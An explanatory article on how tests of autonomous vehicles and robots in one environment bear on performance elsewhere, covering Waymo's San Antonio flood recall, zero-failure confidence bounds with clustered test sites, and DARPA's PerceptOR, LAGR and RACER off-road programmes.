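# Testing autonomous systems across operating environments, and how well they transfer to unfamiliar ones

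## What a test in one environment can say about another

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car, a walking robot or a drone that flies itself, that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and does it with little or no human supervision. Developers build and test these machines in particular places, such as a proving ground, two or three cities or a simulator, and customers then use them in others. Whoever approves the move, such as a transport regulator or an army, must judge from those test results how the machine will behave somewhere it has never worked.

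On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected the water, slowed down and drove in, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. The flood washed the car into a creek in San Antonio, Texas, where Waymo had begun operating only that February, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Waymo's notice said all 3,791 recalled vehicles had the defect, so cars in Phoenix and Los Angeles had presumably been carrying it too before a spring storm in San Antonio exposed it.

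### Terms

The operating environment is the physical and human conditions in which a system works: terrain, weather, light, roads, radio interference and the behaviour of others. An environment is unfamiliar if the developers used no data from it to train or tune the system before the test. Transfer is how well performance in one environment holds in another. It is a matter of degree, so measuring how much performance drops is usually more useful than asking whether the system transfers.

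Developers also specify the conditions in which they intend a system to work, called the operational design domain (ODD), and safety claims hold only within it. Waymo first responded to the flood by shrinking its ODD, which made the fleet safer but did not improve the cars' ability to deal with water. From the day of the incident, weather controls and map changes kept the cars away from times and places with a raised risk of flooded, higher-speed roads.

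The autonomy stack is the software that turns sensor readings into driving, walking or flying commands, and much of it now consists of models that learned from data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data such a model learned from and the data it meets in use. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) describes the training data as coming from a distribution P_train and the data in use as coming from a different distribution, P_test. In covariate shift, the frequency of the inputs x changes but the right answer for each input, p(y | x), stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then works at night. The contrast and brightness change, but the model should still identify a pedestrian as a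 pedestrian. In other cases, the relation between inputs and right answers changes. For example, as a delivery drone's actuators slowly wear, it no longer responds to commands as its learned model of flight predicts.

The ODD and the training data have different limits, which Hodge and colleagues illustrate with a traffic-sign detector. If the car is meant for Europe, Chinese signs are outside the ODD. All European signs are inside it, but the model may not have learned a rare one that appears in only a few training images. An official who confirms that a new town falls within the stated ODD therefore still doesn't know whether the model can cope there.

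Adaptation means changing a system with data from the new environment, either by retraining beforehand or by learning during operation. An intervention occurs when a human takes over or stops the system during a run. Interventions keep tests safe but complicate their results. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a guide to military testing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, points out that a test in which a human steps in cannot show what the system would have done alone. Testing without a human also leaves unknown how well an operator would have intervened. Handover can also be designed into the system. *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* (2024) argues that a network's accuracy will degrade once the data shift beyond some measured amount, and that the system should then stop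 or pass control to a person. This helps only if the system can measure the shift while moving and if stopping is safe where it is.

### Four ways an environment can change

The mildest change is a new value of a known condition: heavier rain than the developers planned for, a steeper slope, a lower sun. Engineers have long handled such changes in physical machines. They know enough aerodynamics to test an aircraft near the edges of its flight envelope and infer that it is safe within those edges and will fail beyond them. Porter and colleagues doubt that this kind of inference works for decisions. The same aerodynamics applies to different aircraft, but two autonomy stacks can reach their decisions in entirely different ways. A tester who cannot see how a stack reaches its decisions has no good basis for inferring its behavior between test points, let alone beyond the last one.

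New combinations of known conditions are harder to spot, because each condition is familiar on its own. Porter and colleagues give the example of a car that learns to find the edge of the road. In many places the ground rises there, at a kerb or a bank, and the car may learn to look for the rise. It then appears to detect road edges well until it reaches a cliff, where the ground doesn't rise, and drives off. The car had encountered many road edges and plenty of ground that did not rise, but not the two together. Waymo's recall looks similar, since the cars could detect flood water and the notice confines the defect to "higher speed roadways". Developers can count which combinations their data contain (combination coverage), but the number of possible combinations grows fast. A real road has more than ten conditions, and even ten with three levels each make 59,049 combinations.

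Some conditions are entirely new to the system, like the Chinese sign for the European car. Counting can't find these, because nobody put them on the list, but developers can try to detect them when they occur. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* suggests working out a model's domain of competence, meaning when and where its individual predictions can be trusted, as a complement to comparing whole distributions. For a robot in the field, knowing this domain is more useful than comparing distributions, because the robot has to decide about the image in front of it now.

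An enemy, unlike the weather, looks for a drone's weaknesses and changes the conditions on purpose. If a system fails in one condition out of a hundred, an enemy who can produce that condition will produce it every time, so a failure rate from peaceful trials is very little help in predicting how the system will perform. Porter and colleagues recommend that testers instead compare how quickly adversaries can find ways to exploit a system with how quickly its makers can counter them. They expect this to test industrial agility at first, more than any one machine.

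These four overlap somewhat, and a move to a new place will often bring several at once, but they need different remedies. More test points help with new values, better-chosen test points help with new combinations, and monitoring and a restricted ODD help with conditions nobody foresaw. Dealing with an opponent requires an organisation that can keep changing the system.

### Three claims that sound alike

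A good test result can support the claim that a system works where it was tested, that it works in similar places, or that its developers can quickly adapt it to a new place. Press releases and procurement documents conflate these claims.

Repeated runs at a site can support the modest claim that a system works there, but only if they include the site's winters and roadworks. A week of trials in June would not cover those conditions.

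To claim that a system works in places similar to the test site, we need tests at several sites and a definition of "similar". We rarely require either for people. Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy*, remark that we are confident an adult can walk on sand, snow and asphalt because we are confident that people have a general method of walking. For a machine, we need evidence that its method is general. Two roads that look alike to a human may differ in the one feature the software uses. We therefore have to judge similarity by what drives the system's decisions, which requires some understanding of them.

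Porter and colleagues use a pressure mine as the extreme case of a system that testers understand. Nobody needs to test one in every type of field to know that it cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, because everybody knows what sets it off. A robot sentry that picks its targets with a neural network has much the same job, but testers don't understand it well enough to skip tests in this way. Porter and colleagues advise testers to predict behaviour before each trial and to look for places where the predictions fail. On this view, an unexpected success should worry a tester about as much as an unexpected failure, since both mean that the tester has misunderstood the system. I think no tester should ignore this standard, though it is an uncomfortable one to apply in a programme with a schedule to keep.

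The claim that developers can make a system work in a new place quickly is about the company as well as the machine. The evidence for it is a record of adaptations, showing how much local data, how many days and how many engineers each one took, and how well the system performed afterwards. A system that needs a week of local data in each new place transfers badly but adapts well. That may suit a delivery firm and be useless to a military unit that deploys tonight. Porter and colleagues want testers to measure this flexibility separately from performance, because developers can over-optimise a system for one task, which raises its score but makes it harder to change later.

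Adapting a system to a new environment can also weaken the evidence from its earlier tests. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that tests support a reliability claim only if the testers ran the same version of the software. If developers retrain the system for a new city, the old test record strictly belongs to a different system. The paper partly addresses this problem with models that project how the failure rate falls from version to version, but those models assume that the past trend continues, and a new environment could well break it. In San Antonio, Waymo updated its software to detect flood water better and react faster to changing weather, and it resumed carrying passengers five months after the flood, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

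### What a clean record is worth

Test reports often come down to a count: so many runs, no failures. Suppose that a system has a true failure rate p per run and that the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one tells you nothing about the next. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Now look for the value of p at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty piece of luck:

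(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n when n is reasonably large, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ten clean runs give a bound of 26%, sixty give 4.9%, and three hundred give 1.0%. A system with a failure rate above the bound would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty, but this does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies below the bound.

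Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns them not to conclude that a treatment is harmless because no events were recorded, and tells them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, in how many patients, and for how long. How thoroughly testers look for failures matters a great deal for robots too. If a safety driver grabbed the wheel twice in sixty runs and the report counts all sixty as successful, the formula will give a misleadingly low figure for the failure rate.

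### Runs at the same site

If a robot completes sixty runs without failure, ten at each of six sites, and all sixty are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 4.9%. But the ten runs at one site share the same ground, weather and landmarks. A robot that gets through once will probably get through again, so each later run at that site adds less evidence than an independent run would.

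Survey statisticians have the same difficulty when they interview many people in each of a few villages, and they correct for it with the design effect. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* gives the formula as 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per cluster and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. When ρ is 0, runs at one site are no more alike than runs at different sites, and when it is 1, all ten runs at a site have the same result. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives an effective sample size, which can replace n in the zero-failure formula.

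With ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the sixty runs are equivalent to about eleven independent ones, and the bound rises to about 24%. With ρ at 1, they are equivalent to only six, one per site, and the bound is 39%. The table includes other ways of arranging the runs.

| Sites | Clean runs per site | Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
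| 6 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 6 | 10 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 24% |
| 6 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 39% |
| 6 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500.5 | 12.0 | 22% |
| 12 | 5 | 0.5 | 3 | 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 40 | 7.2% |
| 60 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 4.9% |

In the row with a thousand runs per site, increasing the total from sixty runs to six thousand at the same six sites lowers the bound only from 24% to 22%. However many runs the testers add, the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of sites divided by ρ, a limit of twelve here. Spreading the original sixty runs over thirty sites lowers the bound far more, but requires a lot of travel.

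A ρ of 0.5 is high by the standards of household surveys, where *Assessing the burden of dengue among household members in Alaminos, Laguna* calls values above 0.4 uncommon in practice. But a high value may be more plausible for test runs, because ten runs at a site usually involve the same software on the same course, while members of a household are different people. Even a small ρ can matter when clusters are big. In the Ebola ring vaccination trial in Guinea, the rings averaged about 80 people and the correlation was about 0.05, according to *A platform trial design for preventive vaccines against Marburg virus*. The formula then gives a design effect of nearly 5 (the paper says about 4, and so counts 600 events as 150). ρ cannot be estimated from a clean record, because sixty successes contain no variation to divide into variation within sites and variation between them.

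Using the design effect this way is an approximation, because the formula describes how clustering widens the uncertainty of an estimated proportion and was not derived for a run of zeros. One can check it against a fuller model in which each site has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. With the same ρ of 0.5 and the same sixty clean runs, that model gives a bound of about 16%, so the 24% is on the cautious side. The two methods agree when ρ is 0 or 1. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) instead uses a conservative Bayesian method that allows for correlated tests, with autonomous vehicles as one of its examples.

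A more serious limit is that every number in the table depends on the six sites being a fair sample of the places where the system will work. If all six are in desert, the result applies only to deserts, and no choice of ρ can extend it to snow. Testers seldom pick sites at random. They pick ones with road access, a permit and a power supply.

### Rare failures

The same formula requires many more runs when the failure is rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The American road death rate at the time was 1.09 per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a run, the zero-failure formula gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

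Kalra and Paddock call this a theoretical lower bound because it assumes that the cars never fail. If the true death rate were 1.09 per 100 million miles, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate no higher than that. According to later RAND testimony, an ordinary driving test can show basic driving skill but cannot assess safety performance.

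The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* puts Waymo's driverless total at 170 million miles by the time of the flood recall. Even with no deaths, that many miles would only support an upper bound of about 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The calculation also treats the miles as independent, although they come from about ten cities and successive versions of the software.

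*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes a conservative Bayesian calculation in which good prior grounds for trusting a vehicle, such as earlier results or knowledge of its design, can reduce the required test miles to a feasible number. When the vehicle moves to a new environment, the assessor has to decide how much of that earlier confidence still applies, and the calculation takes that judgment as an input.

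## DARPA's blind off-road trials: PerceptOR and LAGR

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran two programmes in the 2000s that tested robots on ground their developers had never seen. Perception for Off-Road Robotics (PerceptOR), funded jointly with the US Army, began in fiscal year 2001, according to *DARPA FCS unmanned ground vehicle research initiatives* (2002), and lasted about three years. Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles (LAGR) ran from 2004 to 2008. In both programmes, a robot had to drive cross-country to a GPS position and work out on the way which ground it could cross. For example, it had to tell a bush it could push through from a rock it couldn't, and bushes in Virginia look different from those in Arizona.

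### Rules against rehearsal

Developers who know a test course can prepare for it without meaning to cheat. They notice a ditch on the route and adjust the software until the robot avoids it. The robot then passes, but the test doesn't show what it would do at a different ditch. *How DARPA Structures Its Robotics Programs to Improve Locomotion and Navigation* (Jackel, Hackett and colleagues, 2007) describes a worse practice, in which testers carefully choose the conditions so that a demonstration will probably succeed.

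*The DARPA PerceptOR evaluation experiments* (Krotkov, Fish and colleagues, 2007) describes rules that limited developers' influence over the tests. An independent group ran the experiments, so the people who built a robot did not also choose its course and score its performance. Developers also received little advance knowledge of the courses, which kept them from tuning their software to particular obstacles. They could still prepare for general conditions. For example, a team that knew only that it was going to Arizona could prepare for sand.

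The operators supervised the robots from a distance and did not see a course until testing on it had ended. An operator who had walked the route could have steered a robot around a hazard that its sensors missed by setting the next waypoint (a GPS position to aim for) a few metres to one side. The robot would then have appeared to drive well by itself. The rule limited operators to what the robot transmitted, as on a real mission in unfamiliar terrain.

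### What PerceptOR measured

The testers ran six experiments, with 296 runs covering 130 km in 110 hours. The average run therefore covered about 440 metres in 22 minutes, at an overall speed of 0.33 m/s. By the end of the third and last phase, the most reliable system typically travelled at 0.66 m/s in desert, about half walking pace, and covered 90% of the distance autonomously. Schmittle's 2025 dissertation, *Off-Road Navigation Under Sensing Uncertainty*, gives PerceptOR's maximum speed as 0.3 m/s, but that is closer to the average over all the runs.

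About a year later, in DARPA's 2005 Grand Challenge, a race across the Mojave, Stanford's robot car Stanley drove 212 km in 6 hours 53 minutes. Its average speed of about 8.6 m/s was thirteen times PerceptOR's final speed, but both the vehicle and the task were different. Stanley followed dirt trails, and Jackel and colleagues point out that the race's waypoints defined the route to within a few metres and that few obstacles stood on it. People had already done most of the route-finding for Stanley, whereas the PerceptOR robot had to find its own way between widely spaced waypoints.

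Over the whole programme, emergency stops per kilometre fell by a factor of 22. A robot can avoid emergency stops while still relying heavily on its operator, so the testers also measured radio traffic. The data operators sent to the robots per unit of distance fell by a factor of 46, which suggests the robots needed much less guidance. The data the robots sent back fell only by a factor of 3. *Toward Reliable Off Road Autonomous Vehicles Operating in Challenging Environments*, by the Carnegie Mellon team (Kelly, Amidi and colleagues, 2004), also lists the robots' failure rate and their success in reaching waypoints as measures.

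The factor of 22 is impressive, but it doesn't show how often the robots stopped. Stops could have fallen from 22 per kilometre to one, or from 2.2 to 0.1, which would mean a much more reliable robot. The teams also changed between phases, and only Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center took part in all three, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *PerceptOR*. If weaker teams dropped out, the average rate of stops would have fallen even if no robot had improved.

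The 90% figure also needs careful reading, because on a one-kilometre course it means the robot did not drive 100 metres autonomously, and those were presumably the hardest. If an army sent the robot out of radio range, any such stretch could end the mission.

### Where the robots drove

Team Raptor, one of the competitors, gathered data at Fort Polk in Louisiana and at several places in Colorado, according to *Passive perception system for day/night autonomous off-road navigation* (Rankin, Bergh and colleagues, 2005). It was evaluated at Fort A.P. Hill in Virginia and Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, on courses the sponsor had chosen. If the team had no other data from those two bases, its first visit to each was a test in an unfamiliar environment in the strict sense. Later visits were not, even on new courses, because the developers had already seen how their robot behaved on that kind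 of ground.

The vehicles could mostly manage open ground and dirt roads by themselves, but on other terrain their operators had to step in repeatedly, and natural dead ends trapped them because their sensors had a short range. The final speed of 66 cm/s was measured in desert, so it is a poor guide to speed in the woods of Virginia. The programme's totals combine all the sites, so they do not show how much performance fell between one terrain and another. The 296 runs also took place at only a handful of sites, so they count as far fewer than 296 independent runs.

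### One robot for every team

Each PerceptOR team had its own vehicle, which made results hard to compare. Carnegie Mellon's ground robot had a small unmanned helicopter to scout ahead, while Team Raptor used passive sensors to drive by day and night. If one had beaten the other, the cause might have been the software, the sensors or the helicopter. *DARPA project*, a blog post on LAGR, describes the same problem in the Grand Challenge, where a team that entered a motorcycle was at a severe disadvantage to one with a Hummer.

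For LAGR, DARPA therefore had the National Robotics Engineering Center build a fleet of identical robots, twelve of them in seven months. Each weighed about 100 kg and had two pairs of stereo cameras, GPS, motion sensors and a bumper. Eight teams received two robots each. After three months of practice, they began sending their code to DARPA for monthly tests. A government team ran each team's code on its own identical robot, on a course about 100 metres long that the developers did not know. DARPA changed the course every month, and after each test it gave the teams complete logs of the runs so they could see what had gone wrong.

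The robots came with working navigation software, called the baseline, which was a legacy of PerceptOR and the state of the art in 2004. Teams could replace one module, such as obstacle detection, and leave the rest alone. The testers used the baseline to measure how hard a course was. They ran it on each course and divided a team's average speed by the baseline's:

score = team's average speed / baseline's average speed on the same course.

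In *The DARPA LAGR program*, Jackel, Krotkov and colleagues (2006) acknowledge that LAGR had no absolute measure of performance and offer a relative one, the team's speed divided by the baseline's. If the baseline averages 0.5 m/s in a meadow and 0.2 m/s in a wood, a team that averages 0.75 m/s in the meadow and 0.3 m/s in the wood scores 1.5 on both, although it drives much more slowly in the wood.

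To pass the first 18-month phase, a team had to beat the baseline by 10% on two of the last three tests. DARPA set this threshold low so that teams could try risky ideas, and fixed it in advance so that teams were not competing for a limited number of places and had less reason to hide their methods from one another. All eight teams passed, with speeds from 1.2 to 2.2 times the baseline. The target for the second phase was three times the baseline. Yann LeCun, who led New York University's team, said in Scientific American's *No Directions Required* that the best systems reached 2.5 times, while others credit the programme with reaching three.

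Part of the way through the second phase, Jackel and colleagues wrote that LAGR had doubled performance in under 36 months, whereas the National Research Council had found that off-road speed in complex terrain had taken ten years to double. The comparison is loose because the ten-year figure describes a whole field of different vehicles, while LAGR's describes small robots on short courses, measured against software from a programme that used larger vehicles and other sensors.

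### Learning during the run

Much of LAGR's research aimed to help robots see further. Earlier robots could judge the ground only within about 25 feet, which Larry Jackel, the programme's founder, compared to driving in dense fog. Several teams worked on what Schmittle calls near-to-far learning. A robot's stereo cameras give good measurements of the ground's shape up to about ten metres away. When the robot gets close enough to measure a patch, the software labels that patch as passable or impassable in the images it took earlier from further away. From many such labels, it learns to recognise passable ground up to about 50 metres away.

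Adapting during operation in this way matters a good deal for transfer, because the robot makes its own training data wherever it is and its developers don't need to have visited the place. The method assumes that ground that looks alike is equally easy to cross, which is false when long grass hides a rock. *Performance Evaluation of a Terrain Traversability Learning Algorithm* (Shneier, Shackleford and colleagues, 2006) describes a way to test this kind of terrain-learning module separately. A program picks random points in the robot's camera images, a person labels each point by how easily the robot could cross it, and the researchers count how often the module's output differs from the label. A score for a whole run could not show whether a fault lay in this module or in the path planner.

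The last LAGR test, in San Antonio, Texas, measured how well robots used long-range vision. The testers placed the goal directly behind a dead end made of plastic barriers four feet high. A robot that could not see far enough ahead would drive straight in and then have to feel its way along the wall, and many teams' robots still did this. But they stored a map of what they had hit, and after two runs they had usually mapped the whole wall and could go around it. An average over several runs would therefore mix a robot's ability to handle a new place with its memory of the course, so only the first run is evidence of transfer.

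### What the score leaves out

Dividing by the baseline's speed corrects for a course's overall difficulty, but not for the kind of obstacle that makes it difficult. Dead ends tend to trap short-sighted software like the baseline. If the baseline drives for 100 seconds and then needs another 100 to escape from a trap, a robot that sees the trap in time scores 2 without driving any faster. On a course without traps, the same robot would score 1. DARPA adjusted its tests as the teams improved, so the scores also depend on which weaknesses the testers chose to probe that month.

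The robots' top speed, 1.3 m/s according to Schmittle, also limited the scores. A team could reach three times the baseline's speed only on courses where the baseline averaged less than about 0.43 m/s, so even perfect software would have scored badly on easy ground.

A single speed ratio also doesn't show how a robot got its speed. PerceptOR reported stops, speed and share of autonomous driving separately, so a reader could tell a slow, careful robot from a fast one that needed rescuing. A user who cares mostly about rescues can learn little from LAGR's ratio. Konolige, Agrawal and colleagues (2009), in *Mapping, Navigation, and Learning for Off-Road Traversal*, write that they could typically give their LAGR robot a goal several hundred metres away and expect it to get there. That is closer to what such a user wants to know, but it is the developers' own report, and a 100-metre course could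 not confirm it.

### Few sites and courses that wear out

About 70% of the LAGR tests that DARPA had run by late 2007 took place at Fort Belvoir in Virginia, and the rest in Hanover, New Hampshire, and San Antonio. The tests were monthly but totaled only 27 in three years, according to *DARPA Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR) Project (Concluded)*, a page from NIST, the US standards institute, which took part. The schedule made the tests less blind. Teams received logs from the latest course every month, so they soon had plenty of data from Fort Belvoir, however often the testers moved the course.

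The baseline would have made it possible to measure transfer directly, but Jackel and colleagues give a single range for the tests at the end of the first phase and do not divide it by site. If a team had scored 2 at Fort Belvoir and 1.2 on its first visit to Texas, for example, the difference would have shown how much of its progress was specific to Fort Belvoir.

Testing on unseen courses is also expensive, because a course is new to the teams only for its first test. The expense was clearest in Learning Locomotion, a sister programme in which six teams programmed identical four-legged robots to walk over manufactured boards of artificial terrain. The boards cost too much for DARPA to make a new one for every test, so the testers sometimes turned or tilted an old one instead. This kept robots from succeeding with a memorised sequence of steps, but the teams had still practised on the same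 rocks. LAGR was cheaper to run than earlier programmes because teams sent in their code instead of travelling to the tests.

### What identical hardware hides

When every team uses the same robot, differences in score on the same course come from the software, apart from luck and changes in the light. Common hardware also let NIST combine the teams' work in the second phase, when it built a controller that could take modules from different teams and entered it in eight tests.

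Because LAGR kept the robot the same, its tests could not show whether the software depended on it. The robots were suited only to terrain where solid obstacles stood no more than about 5 cm high, and at 1.3 m/s a mistake usually meant a bump. On a faster vehicle, the same mistake could cause a wreck, and the software would have less time to avoid it. The cameras also stayed the same, so the tests could not show whether a classifier that had learned colours through one lens would work through another. Learning Locomotion controlled the conditions even more tightly. An external motion-capture system tracked the robot, and the software received a laser scan of the terrain board, which gave it almost perfect knowledge of its surroundings. This is a sensible way to study walking, but good results there do not show how well the software would work on a robot that has to see where it puts its feet.

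DARPA moved some of the software to another vehicle, Crusher, which was far more capable off-road. According to Schmittle, Crusher combined advances from PerceptOR and LAGR and crossed a 20 km desert course at an average of 3.5 m/s. That was more than five times PerceptOR's final desert speed from a few years earlier. It is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the software, because Crusher's hardware was also much better. DARPA's later RACER programme again used common vehicles and courses that the teams had not seen.

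## DARPA RACER: fast driving on unfamiliar terrain

LAGR's robots could not exceed 1.3 m/s, too slow to travel with tanks. Stuart Young of DARPA estimates in AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles* that an M1 Abrams tank averages about 28 km/h (7.8 m/s). Young managed Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER), which ran from 2021 to early 2026 and aimed to reach such speeds without a detailed map of the terrain.

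Driving faster makes unfamiliar ground harder to judge. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, gauges the height of a rock in much the same way in Virginia as in Arizona. But *Learning-on-the-Drive* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports that off-road lidar measurements become sparse and noisy beyond about 30 metres. At 10 m/s, a vehicle covers that distance in three seconds. To plan further ahead, the software has to judge ground by its appearance in camera images, which varies greatly between regions.

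Earlier military systems averaged at most 2.5 m/s in complex off-road terrain, according to DARPA's *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* (2020), a call for research on simulation. Crusher had averaged 3.5 m/s on its desert course, so DARPA was presumably referring to harder terrain.

### Common vehicles and shared data

In October 2021, DARPA chose teams from Carnegie Mellon University, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the University of Washington. As in LAGR, every team received the same vehicle, here a two-ton Polaris off-road buggy with several lidars, stereo and infrared cameras, radar and motion sensors. DARPA also shared more than 100 terabytes of sensor data from over 500 km of terrain in the Mid-Atlantic and on the West Coast, according to its *RACER Revs Up for Checkered Flag Goal of High-Speed, Off-Road Autonomy* (2022). The sensors produce four terabytes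 an hour, so the data covers roughly 25 hours of driving.

Young told AFCEA that the programme would never have enough data, because off-road ground varies too much. The teams therefore combined ordinary deep learning with self-supervised learning, which takes its labels from the robot's own measurements. DARPA also paid for simulators, but it acknowledged in its call that they were poor at modelling how a vehicle of several tons pushes through soil and vegetation. It also acknowledged there that developers still confirmed performance mainly in the real world.

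DARPA never gave the teams data from the test courses. The teams got data from similar terrain in the first phase, and DARPA planned to give them much less in the second. The vehicles relied on their own sensors, partly because even the best maps Young's team could get weren't detailed enough. For the second phase, DARPA planned to add coarse maps for planning longer routes.

DARPA is less clear about whether the software needs GPS. *RACER's finish line* (2026), the agency's closing account, describes the finished software as "independent of GPS", but Young speaks in the same article of decreasing reliance on it. The article describes no test in which GPS was jammed or switched off.

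### Targets and published results

The programme's minimum goal is to match a human driver's speed off road, according to DARPA's web page *RACER*. Second-phase teams also had to reach twice the speed set in the first phase's metrics, on longer courses and with fewer interventions, according to DARPA's *RACER’s off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023). Neither source gives figures for these targets, so the most concrete benchmark is the tank's 28 km/h (about 17 mph).

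DARPA planned field experiments about every six months and held eight in all.

| Experiment | Date | Place | Runs | Distance | Speed reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March–April 2022 | Fort Irwin, California | over 40, on six courses | about 2 miles each | just under 20 mph |
| 2 | September 2022 | Camp Roberts, California | – | – | – |
| 3 | March 2023 | Fort Irwin | over 55 | 246 miles in 24.6 hours | about 25 mph |
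| 4 | late 2023 | military training areas in Texas | over 30 | over 150 miles | up to 30 mph |
| 5–7 | two planned for 2024 | – | – | – | – |
| 8 | by January 2026 | Fort Irwin | – | – | – |

DARPA's closing account gives no figures for any of the last four. Figures for the second experiment would have been especially useful, because DARPA designed it to change the environment in a known way. At Fort Irwin, in the Mojave Desert, the main difficulty had been to recognise and avoid obstacles at speed. Camp Roberts added bigger and steeper hills, slippery ground and the need to plan further ahead, according to DARPA's *RACER’s Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022). Comparing the same three teams at the two sites, six months apart, would have given some idea of how much performance they lost in the hills. The only details of the second experiment in the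 releases on later ones are its date and location.

The speeds in the last column are the highest the vehicles reached. Only Experiment 3 has both a distance and a time. Its vehicles drove 246 miles in 24.6 hours, an average of 10 mph (4.5 m/s). That is nearly twice DARPA's figure for earlier systems, but less than 60% of the tank's average. If the 24.6 hours include time at a standstill, the vehicles drove somewhat faster than this when moving. Young said that the common vehicles let DARPA compare the software with human drivers. The release doesn't give human times on the same courses, which would have served as a baseline, as the baseline software did in LAGR.

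It is also impossible to tell whether the second phase doubled the first phase's speed, because DARPA gave no driving time for Experiment 4 from which to calculate an average. The top speed rose only from about 25 mph to 30.

The missing intervention counts matter even more, because a buggy that averages 10 mph and needs help every ten miles is much more autonomous than one that averages the same speed but needs help every half mile. In Experiment 3, the vehicles drove with nobody on board for the first time, while a safety operator followed in another vehicle. Young said the teams had raised their speed while reducing "any interaction with the vehicle". Twenty years earlier, PerceptOR's testers had at least published how much the rate of emergency stops had fallen.

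### Texas without practice

Of the experiments with published figures, the fourth is the best test of transfer. According to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024), the two remaining teams, led by the University of Washington and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had never driven at the Texas sites or received sensor data from them, and DARPA allowed no practice before the official runs. The 15 square miles of terrain included dense vegetation, hidden ditches and creek crossings. As in PerceptOR, however, the teams knew where they were going and could prepare for the general conditions.

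By contrast, the first-phase teams had already driven in the Fort Irwin desert a year before they returned for Experiment 3. The rise from 20 to 25 mph between the two visits shows progress on a familiar type of terrain, even if the courses were new.

The vehicles completed over 30 runs of 3 to 10 miles in Texas, which is good evidence that the software still worked in a new region. It is weaker evidence of how well the vehicles drove there, because the teams could improve their software on site during the experiment and DARPA reported only one total for the first and later runs together. DARPA also reported equivalent performance at night, but gave no figures to support this.

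### A heavier vehicle and two Army trials

DARPA wanted software that would work on any vehicle, but LAGR could not test this because its robots were identical. In Texas, RACER added a second type of vehicle, which runs on tracks, weighs 12 tons and is 20 feet long. The buggy steers with its front wheels, while the tracked vehicle steers by driving its two tracks at different speeds, so the software has to predict quite different movements.

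At its first appearance, the heavy vehicle drove over 30 miles while automatically following a route. DARPA used these miles to test low-level control and collect data, so they don't show that the buggy's software could navigate on its own in the heavy vehicle.

The Army ran two trials near the end of the programme. In October 2025, an engineer brigade at Fort Hood, Texas, used the heavy vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. In November, soldiers of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment sent the buggies on long-range reconnaissance during an exercise at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin. The buggies worked for the side that plays the enemy, so the opposing troops had reason to find and stop them. DARPA quotes a sergeant who thought the system worked very well.

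These trials show that soldiers could use the vehicles for real tasks, which no test course can show. But DARPA does not report distances, failures or interventions, or describe how the opposing troops responded to the robots. The Fort Irwin trial also took place in the desert where the programme had begun testing more than three years earlier.

### How a vehicle learns which ground is rough

Young told AFCEA about a site with barbed wire fences, which RACER's software had no category for. Software that sorts terrain into a fixed list of categories will always have such gaps. A vehicle can instead learn which ground is rough from how bumpy its own ride is.

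*SALON* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2024) describes a vehicle that starts with almost no knowledge of the local terrain and learns as it drives. The Army Research Laboratory funded this Carnegie Mellon work, and the results are not from RACER.

The software begins with appearance. A vision network that has learned from a very large collection of images converts each part of the camera image into several hundred numbers, and similar-looking surfaces get similar numbers. This is too much data to map in real time. The researchers therefore sorted features from earlier images into clusters, and the software describes each new point by its distance from every cluster's centre:

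q_k = ‖d − F_k‖₁

Here d is the point's list of numbers, F_k is the centre of cluster k, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. Lidar measures where each point is, so the software can place the descriptions on a grid map seen from above.

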